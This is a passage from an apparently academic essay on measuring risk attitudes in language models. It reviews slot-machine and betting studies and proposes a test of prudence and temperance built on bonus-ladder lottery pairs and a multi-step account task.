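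In half the games every bet was \$10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from \$5 to \$100. The researchers also tested every combination of five additions to the prompt, such as telling the model to set itself a target or stating the chance of winning. This gave 64 conditions, which each model played 50 times, for 19,200 games in total.

| Model | Bankrupt with \$10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average free bet |
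|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | \$23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | \$10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | \$44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | \$17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | \$20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | \$23.80 |

All six models are small or old, and Lee and colleagues leave frontier-scale models to future work. Newer models follow expected value more often on single questions, so they might stop sooner, but this experiment does not show whether they do.

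Bet size explains part of the gap between the two kinds of game. With \$10 bets, a player must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and the models stopped after about two to nine rounds on average. To allow for this, the researchers gave three of the models a maximum bet of between \$10 and \$70. In some games the model had to bet the maximum whenever it bet, and in others it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Free betting still led to more bankruptcies, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. But the models also played more when they could choose the amount. GPT-4o-mini always placed a bet and always bet again after its first loss when betting was free, but with a compulsory \$70 bet it played in only 36% of games and never bet again after its first loss.

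A further comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B, shows that the freedom to change the bet every round mattered most. The model went bankrupt 2% of the time when the game fixed the bet at \$70, 5% when it chose an amount at the start and had to keep to it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. In the last case, its average bet was less than half the fixed \$70, but it lost its money because it kept playing for about 16 rounds instead of one.

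Bankruptcy rates also varied with the prompt. In an analysis of four models, free betting led to bankruptcy in 11.5% of games when the prompt had none of the five additions and 59% when it had all of them. The large gaps at equal maximum bets also come from prompts with all five additions. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt.

### Whether loss chasing is imprudent

When models could choose their bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Both figures overstate escalation because the calculation counts every decrease as zero. The share also rises after a loss if the bet stays the same. Someone who bets \$20 out of \$100, loses and bets \$20 again has raised their share by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. Some of the loss chasing is probably real, though, since five of the six models wrote about recovering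 losses more often when they could choose their bets.

Prudence concerns risks that someone has to bear. A player can leave a slot machine at any time, so loss chasing is not a direct test of prudence. It resembles the opposite of prudence because the player takes larger risks when poorer. But continuing to play already conflicts with ordinary risk aversion, since a risk-averse player who knew the odds would never bet.

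Prospect theory offers a familiar explanation of loss chasing. People who judge outcomes relative to their starting balance may seek risk when they are behind and avoid it when they are ahead. If they had to take a small fair gamble, they would rather take it after a loss than after a win, which is the imprudent choice. Yet with the usual exponents between 0 and 1, their value curve has a positive third derivative over both gains and losses, which would normally indicate prudence. The imprudence comes from the reference point, where the second derivative switches from positive to negative as wealth rises, so checking the derivatives only on either side of that point would miss it.

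### Why a sequence is harder to read than a lottery

In a long task, the best action depends on what the model believes about the odds and on what it can do later. Only a quarter of the slot-machine prompts stated both the chance of winning and the payout. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. When the models could choose how much to bet, this information reduced bankruptcies from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, which suggests that these two models had gone bankrupt more from misjudging the game than from liking risk. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. The information also amounts to a recommendation to stop, so obedience may explain some of the drop.

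In a second task, models chose between a safe exit and three gambles that lose money on average. Telling them to set a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from 19% to 36%. Large bets can make sense for someone with a target. A slot-machine player who has \$100 and wants \$200 will get there about 26% of the time with \$10 bets, but about 45% of the time if they always bet just enough to reach the target, or everything they have when that isn't enough. They would start by betting \$50 and, after a loss, bet the other \$50, which would count as loss chasing and extreme betting under the study's measures. However, a fixed target can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because in 25% to 37% of the games where they were told to set a target, they raised one they had already stated.

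The target instruction also led models to choose the riskiest gamble more often. In the version for open-weight models, the three gambles paid 1.8, 3.6 or 9 times the stake, with chances of 50%, 25% and 10% respectively. The riskiest gamble therefore has the highest variance and the most positive skewness (2.7, against 1.2 and 0 for the others). Choosing it could reflect a preference for risk, a preference for positive skewness, or the fact that it offers the best chance of reaching the target.

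Bets also compound when each stake is a percentage of current wealth. Someone who starts with 100 and stakes 30% of their money on each of two fair coin flips ends with 169, 91 or 49. Each flip is symmetrical, but the final outcome is right-skewed because the second stake is 39 after a win and 21 after a loss. A flat stake of 30 would lead to 160, 100 or 40, with no skew. Someone who habitually bets a fixed percentage therefore takes the larger risk when they are richer, as a prudent person would, and a researcher could easily mistake this habit for a prudent preference.

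A player who maximises expected value but needs a minimum balance to continue can appear to avoid risk until they lose money and then start to gamble. Suppose that tomorrow the player can enter a project that costs \$100 and returns \$120. With \$100 in hand, they turn down a fair coin flip to win or lose \$50 today. They would end with \$170 after a win and \$50 after a loss, an average of \$110, when they could have had \$120 for certain. With only \$50, they accept the same flip, because a win would let them enter the project, so the flip raises their average final balance from \$50 to \$60.

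### Signals inside the models

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama and Gemma, the numbers these models compute while processing a prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder to translate the activations into simpler features, then tried to predict from those features what share of its balance the model was about to bet. In slot-machine games set aside for testing, the features explained 17% of the variation in that share for Gemma and 11% for Llama, after allowing for the balance and the round number.

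The researchers also changed the bets by altering the models' activations. They took the average activations from rounds in which a model bet boldly for its situation and subtracted the average from cautious rounds. Adding this difference to the activations during play made both models bet more, and removing the same component lowered their bets by 4 to 5 percent of the balance. Pushing the activations in the direction that best predicted the bets had no clear effect.

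These results show that something inside the two models influences how much they bet, but the results don't distinguish between risk attitudes of different orders. A general push towards larger bets could come from lower risk aversion, optimism about winning or a tendency to write larger numbers.

### Perceived danger and boldness

A large bet may mean that a model accepts a danger or that it doesn't notice one. Sun and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in their drone, triage and investment tasks, which they gave to 100 people and six models. They used each participant's danger ratings and decisions to fit a curve predicting how boldly the participant would act at each level of perceived danger. The curve is higher for participants who act more boldly at the same perceived danger, and its average height is the measure of risk attitude.

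The danger rating is easier to separate from the decision in the triage and investment tasks, where participants gave the rating before or when they decided. In the drone task, which has the most steps, they gave it after the flight. A model that flew boldly and hit several walls might rate the environment as dangerous because of those collisions, so the rating partly reflects the model's own decisions.

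The measure of boldness in the drone task is also doubtful. It counts up-and-down moves as cautious corrections for a hidden wind, but the wind only pushes the drone forwards or backwards. Moving up or down can help the drone get around walls but can't undo the drift.

These flaws make it hard to interpret the results for Grok 4, the only model that broke the otherwise stable ranking. It was the most cautious model in triage and investment but the boldest with the drone, which could reflect a real change of attitude in a longer task or the flawed measure. Grok 4 was also less consistent within a task. Among triage trials with similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, while every other model did so at least 91% of the time.

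The models' attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on many people's feedback pulls models towards an average attitude. But six random draws from a bell-shaped distribution cover only about half the range of 100 draws, so some narrowing would appear even if models varied as much as people do. The human estimates may also be noisier, since people had at most 15 minutes for each task while every model completed 100 trials. If the narrowing is real, a set of current models would probably lack some of the attitudes found in human experiments, such as the consistent intemperance of a minority of people.

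### What models say they prefer and what they do

Most comparisons of stated and enacted preferences have little to do with risk. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles models express in response to general prompts with their choices in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from survey questions to detailed scenarios. But a choice in a scenario is still one hypothetical answer and cannot show what a model would do in a task with several steps.

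*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. The answers were consistent, and all five models advised users to donate to the recipients they ranked highly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

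The preferences had much less influence on the models' work. When correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In 69 harder tasks, which required the models to use tools over several steps, the recipient had no detectable effect on success. Slama and colleagues warn that this test could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find one in another multi-step task, where models' persistence depended on who would receive the donation.

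Inconsistent answers don't seem to explain gaps between utility and behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which describes such a gap, utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices.

Preferences about money that are inferred from direct questions may also be poor predictors of behavior in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences to their answers to direct questions and used them to predict the outcomes of strategic games. The predictions covered only the final round, when there are no later decisions to plan for, which removes one difficulty in interpreting a sequence of choices. The predictions still differed from the results, most consistently for the amount of money the model itself received, which is the kind of payoff that experiments on risk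 usually use.

*KellyBench* (2026) is the comparison closest to risk attitudes and includes newer models than the slot-machine study. The models managed a pot of money while betting on football matches. A well-known method for doing this is the Kelly rule, which sets each bet at the share of one's money that maximises the average logarithm of wealth. Log utility is prudent and temperate, so a model that followed the rule exactly would show both traits in its betting.

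Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many then used flat stakes, fixed percentages or round numbers. GPT-5.4 discussed it at length before adopting a simpler schedule. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a more cautious version of the rule but never managed to run it. In the end it accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. That bet alone would suggest an extreme liking for risk, even though the model's reasoning suggested log utility.

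### Prudence and temperance in action

A prudent model acting over many steps would hold reserves before an uncertain step. Suppose it has a fixed budget of money or computing time, and the amount a later step will need becomes less predictable while its average stays the same. The model would then use less of the budget on the earlier steps, which is precautionary saving within a single task.

In a task with many steps, an agent shows temperance by taking less of a second independent risk, or none of it, while a first is unresolved. For example, someone with log utility and \$100 would stake \$20 on an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. If they were still waiting on an unrelated coin flip to win or lose \$50, they would stake only about \$12.

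Neither kind of behaviour is conclusive by itself. An expected-value maximiser who needs \$100 to enter a project also protects their reserves, because they can't enter with less. A test of enacted prudence should therefore avoid such thresholds and make the final payoff rise steadily with the remaining reserves.

Waiting for an open bet to settle is also ambiguous evidence of temperance, because the chooser then knows how much money it has. In the example above, the log-utility chooser would stake \$30 after winning the first bet and \$10 after losing it, so waiting has value apart from temperance. A test of enacted temperance would have to keep the timing of the second bet fixed and change only whether the first is still open.

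None of the studies described here measures prudent or temperate behaviour. The slot machine settles each bet before the next, so models never face two risks at once. Its bets also lose money on average, so expected value alone can explain holding money back. The investment task used by Sun and colleagues involves several risks at once, but their returns are correlated. *KellyBench* requires models to decide how much money to keep in reserve, but the staking failures it describes mainly show that models did not carry out their plans. To measure prudent behaviour in *KellyBench*, a researcher would have to make later bets less predictable without changing their average return, and check whether models staked less beforehand.

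## Giving prudence and temperance tests to a language model

No published study appears to have given a language model risk apportionment pairs, or gambles that differ in skewness or kurtosis but have the same average and variance. The test below is therefore a proposal, and its predicted answers come from calculation.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) comes closest to a skewness test, though it was not designed as one. It compared GPT-4o's certainty equivalents with those that Tversky and Kahneman published for people in 1992. A 5% chance of 100 and a 95% chance of 100 have the same variance but opposite skewness. People's median certainty equivalents were 14 for the first gamble, which is 9 above its average payoff, and 78 for the second, which is 17 below. GPT-4o's were 5 and 95, exactly the averages. The model showed no reaction to skewness, but it could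 have answered by calculating the averages. That method cannot decide between the options in a prudence or temperance pair, because both have the same average.

Newer test collections also cover only ordinary risk aversion. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) requires risk-aversion questions to offer a riskier option with a higher average outcome and a safer option with a lower one.

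### Ties and the price of a preference

An expected-value maximiser is indifferent between the two lotteries in a pair, so its answer shows only how it breaks ties. It might pick whichever lottery comes first, or the one labelled A. Presenting each pair in both orders and with both labellings would reveal either pattern.

A model can also break a tie based on the lotteries themselves. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 always chose the risk-free option when the options had equal averages. But GPT-4o-mini gambled in 57% of the ties that Marks and Vollberg gave it.

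The two lotteries in a prudence or temperance pair have equal variances as well as equal means, so a preference for lower variance gives no reason to choose either one. A model that broke the tie by picking the lottery with the better worst outcome would choose the prudent or temperate lottery every time, regardless of order or labels, even though it would not give up any money for it.

The experimenter can measure the strength of the model's preference by adding a sure amount, the bonus, to every payoff of the imprudent or intemperate lottery and finding the bonus at which the model switches to it. An expected-value maximiser switches as soon as the bonus is above zero, however it breaks ties. A negative switching point means that the model prefers the imprudent or intemperate lottery enough to accept lower payoffs for it.

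*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used a similar method for a different preference. The researchers told models about two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people tend to favour one. The models then chose between a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a safe payment in one currency, worth 100%, 80% or 50% of the lottery's expected value. A model that accepted 5 units of its favourite currency gave up half the expected value.

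Price cuts of that size would be far too large here, because in the worked pairs a log-utility chooser needs a bonus of only 3.9% of the average payoff to switch for prudence and 0.76% for temperance. The table gives the switching points for this and other kinds of chooser.

| Chooser | Prudence pair | Temperance pair |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic utility | 0 | 0 |
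| Log utility | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| Constant relative risk aversion, $\gamma = 2$ | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Straight value curve with people's average probability weighting | 7.8 | −0.6 |
| Looks only at the worst outcome | 30 | 30 |
| Looks only at the best outcome | 30 | −30 |

A simple count of prudent choices would give the last five choosers the same perfect score. The bonuses separate most of them, but the chooser with $\gamma = 2$ and the one with distorted probabilities have almost the same switching point for prudence and differ only in their answers on temperance.

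### Building the ladder of bonuses

The steps between bonuses must be smaller than the effect being measured. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* uses steps of one token for a gamble that averages ten. Scaled to the temperance pair, that step would be 10, about thirteen times the bonus that a log-utility chooser needs. Steps of 0.2 from −3 to 5 would suit the temperance pair, and steps of 0.5 from −3 to 10 the prudence pair. A few more bonuses as far out as ±35 would identify choosers who look only at the best or worst outcome.

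Answers at a bonus of exactly zero show how the model breaks ties, so the experimenter should report them but leave them out when estimating the switching point.

Larger gambles make temperance much easier to detect. If both gambles in the worked pair grow from plus or minus 30 to plus or minus 45, the log-utility bonus rises about sevenfold, from 0.76 to 5.2, while the product of the two variances rises only fivefold. The bonus rises faster because the worst payoff in the intemperate lottery falls to 10, and losses reduce log utility far more at such low payoffs. But a model may also avoid that lottery just because it includes a payoff as low as 10. Testing both sizes would show whether the model's bonus grows smoothly or jumps.

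Small bonuses also make one lottery's payoffs less round than the other's. Adding 0.76 to the intemperate lottery changes its payoffs to 160.76, 100.76 and 40.76, while the temperate lottery still pays 130 or 70. A model might favour the lottery with round numbers. Starting both lotteries from irregular amounts, such as 103.27, would remove this difference.

Each bonus should appear in a fresh conversation. Basing each amount on the previous answer, as the German experiment did, saves time with people, but one random error by a model would misdirect the rest of the search. If earlier answers were in the same conversation, the model might also make its later ones consistent with them.

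### Checking the test on models with known preferences

Before interpreting an ordinary model's answers, an experimenter should check that the test gives correct results for models known to have or lack prudence and temperance. Existing training methods could produce both kinds of model.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models towards constant absolute risk aversion with a coefficient of 0.01, which implies both prudence and temperance. If that training carried over to the worked pairs, the model would switch at bonuses of 0.88 for prudence and 0.10 for temperance. Tripling all the amounts would raise these to 19.2 and 6.3, which are much easier to measure. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to follow quadratic utility, which implies neither attitude, so both of its switching points should be zero.

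If the first model also switched at zero, either the test or the training could be at fault. A simulated chooser can help show which. This is a program that answers the same questions by applying a known utility function and adding random errors, and the analysis should recover the bonuses built into it. Schneider and Sutter report a similar check of their method in *Supplemental Appendix to Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*. In their main simulation with added noise, the estimated attitudes correlated at more than 0.95 with the true ones.

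### Features to vary

A preference for where a risk falls should survive changes that leave the payoffs alone. The experimenter can assign these versions at random, so that each answer contributes to every comparison:

| Feature | Versions | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Order and labels | Either lottery first, and either labelled A | Position or label habits |
| Form | Compound or reduced | Responding to the story and not the payoffs |
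| Wording | Fixed amount as a gain or a loss | Framing |
| Amounts | New or published | Recall of known experiments |
| Payoff | Money, tokens or computing time | Not wanting more of the good |
| Recipient | The model or a user | Predicting someone else's preference |
| Reasoning | On or off | Dependence on explicit calculation |
| Starting wealth | Low, medium or high | Opposite attitudes that cancel out |

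In the reduced form, the temperate lottery has two possible payoffs and the intemperate one has three, so a model that picks the temperate one could be choosing the shorter list. The experimenter can avoid this by listing eight equally likely payoffs for each, with repeats. In the compound form, both options contain the same coin and gambles and differ only in where the gambles are placed. A model that prefers the prudent lottery only in the compound form may be repeating advice about spreading risks. The experimenter can ask the model to work out the final payoffs in a separate conversation, which tests comprehension without prompting a calculation before the choice. Deck and Schlesinger had students answer comprehension questions before they made their choices.

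**Gains and losses.** A test comparing gains with losses should change only the description and keep the final amounts the same. For example, a chooser can start with 60 and possibly gain 40, or start with 100 and possibly lose 40. Deck and Schlesinger's version with losses changed two things at once, but a test of models can change one at a time.

Published amounts may appear in a model's training text along with people's answers. An experimenter should generate most pairs afresh and keep them private, but include some published ones, such as Deck and Schlesinger's \$15 with two gambles of plus or minus \$5. If a model is temperate only on the published pairs, recall is the likely reason. Even with new numbers, a model may recognise the structure of the test and give the answer it associates with prudence.

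**Goods and recipients.** The bonus measures a preference only if the chooser wants more of the good, so each good needs a few questions in which one option plainly offers more of it. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third, clearly worse lottery to a pair can change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, so these questions should be separate. When the user is the recipient, the experimenter should also ask what bonus most people would need. If the two answers match, the model may be predicting the user's preference.

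**Reasoning.** *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* did not compare answers with and without reasoning when it tested current models, because some models can't answer without reasoning. A test of prudence can make this comparison only in models that allow both settings. It should report the two results separately, because a model could easily be prudent when it answers at once and switch at zero when it calculates.

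Lau and Yoo (2022) found that the strength of a person's prudence and temperance varied over the range of incomes in their experiment, and warned that counting choices can hide mixed attitudes. A model that was prudent at a wealth of 100 and equally imprudent at 1,000 would make the prudent choice half the time overall, as would a model that answered at random.

### Estimating the switching point

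Let $b$ be the bonus and $b^*$ the switching point. The odds that a model picks the imprudent lottery can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{imprudent})}{P(\text{prudent})} = \kappa\,(b-b^*) \pm \alpha,$$

where $\kappa$ is how strongly the model responds to money and $\alpha$ is its bias towards the first option. The sign is plus when the imprudent lottery comes first and minus when it comes second. The model therefore appears to switch at $b^*-\alpha/\kappa$ in one order and $b^*+\alpha/\kappa$ in the other, and the average of the two is $b^*$.

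Buchanan and Foster's estimates for Qwen 3 14B imply an $\alpha/\kappa$ of about 2.2 if one unit of money moves the model's scores as much as one percentage point of return. With log-utility preferences, the model would then switch at 0.9 or 5.3 in the prudence pair and at −1.4 or 3.0 in the temperance pair, depending on the order. An experimenter who used only one order for the temperance pair could therefore report either clear intemperance or strong temperance. The ladder also has to extend below zero to capture the switch at −1.4.

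Varying the sampling temperature provides a further check, because raising it should flatten the curve without moving $b^*$. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses a design that would work here, with about 100 basic problems, each in three versions that balance the positions, at five temperatures. If $b^*$ moved with the temperature in the proposed test, the formula would describe the model's choices poorly.

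With open-weight models that answer immediately, the experimenter can read the model's scores for each answer instead of sampling repeatedly. Reasoning models need repeated runs because their reasoning differs from run to run.

### One model is not a population

Suppose a model makes the prudent choice in 60% of 1,000 answers, and 60% of 1,000 people make it when each answers once. The human result could come from 600 people who always prefer the prudent lottery and 400 who never do, while the model's could come from one weak preference and a lot of randomness. Collecting more answers from the model makes the estimate for that model more precise but doesn't increase the number of choosers in the sample.

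The closest human counterpart to one model is one participant who answers many times. In the experiment by Noussair and colleagues, the most common result was five prudent choices out of five. A model with a fixed 60% chance of choosing the prudent answer would make five prudent choices in 8% of sets of five.

A claim about models in general needs evidence from many models, and models from the same developer or with similar training data are not independent. Nine positive switching points among twelve unrelated models would still be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Assigning different human characters to one model would produce more variety, but it would measure how the model predicts such people would choose.

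### How many answers are needed

For a simple count with no bonus, an experimenter might want an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% rate of prudent answers from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent answers required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

Repeated answers to the same pair are not independent evidence about prudence, because they share whatever is peculiar to its numbers. If the correlation between two answers to the same pair is $\rho$ and each pair gets $m$ answers, the total rises to $194\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, this gives:

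| Answers per pair | Different pairs | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 254 |
| 10 | 72 | 720 |
| 50 | 61 | 3,050 |

The experiment needs at least 59 different pairs, however many times the model answers each one. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and repeating a question adds almost no information. The assumed $\rho$ of 0.3 should be replaced with an estimate from a small pilot study.

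The number of answers the bonus method needs depends on which attitude is being tested. For a model with log-utility preferences and Qwen 3 14B's responsiveness and position bias, about 285 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting temperance if the bonuses were spread evenly over 6 units either side of the model's switching point. Prudence would in principle need fewer than 20, because its effect is larger and the required number falls with the square of the effect. These figures assume that all pairs behave alike, so the experiment would again need more pairs to allow for differences between them.

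A model that calculates carefully may flip its choices completely between one bonus and the next. If so, repeating the questions adds nothing, and only smaller steps between bonuses can improve the estimate. Even then, the test could only set an upper limit on the model's prudence, because a model with a tiny positive switching point would look the same as an expected-value maximiser.

### The same gambles in a task with several steps

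The next stage would check whether a model acts on its stated preference. An ordinary saving task is unsuitable because the scoring rule alone can make a model's saving look prudent. If each period's points were the logarithm of the credits spent in it, a model that maximised its expected points would save the same 11.2 as the log-utility person in the two-period problem. If points were proportional to credits, it would have no reason to save.

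Existing games don't separate the causes either. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play poker and either raised the compulsory bets for everyone or reduced one player's chips. Higher compulsory bets generally made the models take fewer risks, while the effect of having fewer chips varied by model. Poker players with few chips should change their strategy anyway, because the number of chips they have affects which bets are profitable and how opponents respond.

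A better task would reproduce the lottery pairs exactly. An agent manages two accounts of 100 credits each over about twenty steps of routine work, such as checking invoices and recording payments. A fee takes 40 credits from one account. The agent must then sign a contract that gains or loses 30 credits with equal chances, and decides which account it applies to. At the end, a fair coin flip determines which account is the payoff, and the other is discarded.

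The lottery is prudent if the contract goes on the richer account and imprudent if it goes on the poorer one. The temperance test has no fee, and the agent signs two independent contracts, either on the same account or on different ones. The coin is needed to select which balance counts, because if both counted, the total would be the same wherever the contracts went.

As before, the rules can offer a bonus, a sure amount added to both accounts if the agent puts the contract on the poorer one. Since each run costs far more than a single answer, the experimenter should use the model's earlier answers to choose the bonuses. For a model with a stated switching point of 3.1, the experimenter would offer 1.5 in some runs and 4.5 in others. If the model's actions match its answers, it should mostly choose the richer account at 1.5 and the poorer one at 4.5. About a dozen runs at each bonus would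 usually be enough to detect a drop from 80% to 20% in how often it chooses the richer account.

Mistakes in carrying out the task could hide an agent's preference, as the failed betting plans in *KellyBench* suggest. The agent should therefore record the two balances and its intended choice before signing. If it records the wrong balances or signs for the account it did not intend to choose, it has made an execution error, and the run is weak evidence about prudence.

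### Predictions to fix in advance

With so many versions, an experimenter could find some combination that makes almost any model look human. The criteria therefore need to be public before the first answer comes in. For amounts on the scale of the worked pairs, reasonable ones would be:

- **Human-like.** The switching point for prudence is reliably above zero in both forms of presentation and under both gain and loss wording. Temperance is weaker, and it fades when one of the two gambles shrinks to a tenth of its size, as it did in the Dutch panel.
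- **Calculation.** Both switching points lie within 0.2 of zero, with narrow enough margins of error to exclude anything larger. The answers at a bonus of exactly zero don't matter.
- **A simple rule.** The model switches near 30 or −30 in the worked pairs, and the switching point moves with the best or worst payoff when the amounts change.
- **Noise.** Larger bonuses don't make the model more likely to take them, or changes of order, label or wording move the switching point by more than its average distance from zero. A model that calculates passes the second check if those changes move it by less than 0.2.

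A model could also be prudent and intemperate. Such a model could still resemble people, because the students in Deck and Schlesinger's experiment chose this way on average and some people do so consistently. The experimenter should report this pattern as a separate result and check whether probability weighting explains it.

The human-like category also includes models that apply a textbook utility function. Noussair and colleagues' two additional choices would help to identify these models. Researchers could directly compare the strength of models' and people's preferences by recruiting people to answer the same pairs with the same bonuses, as Ge and colleagues did for their gambles.
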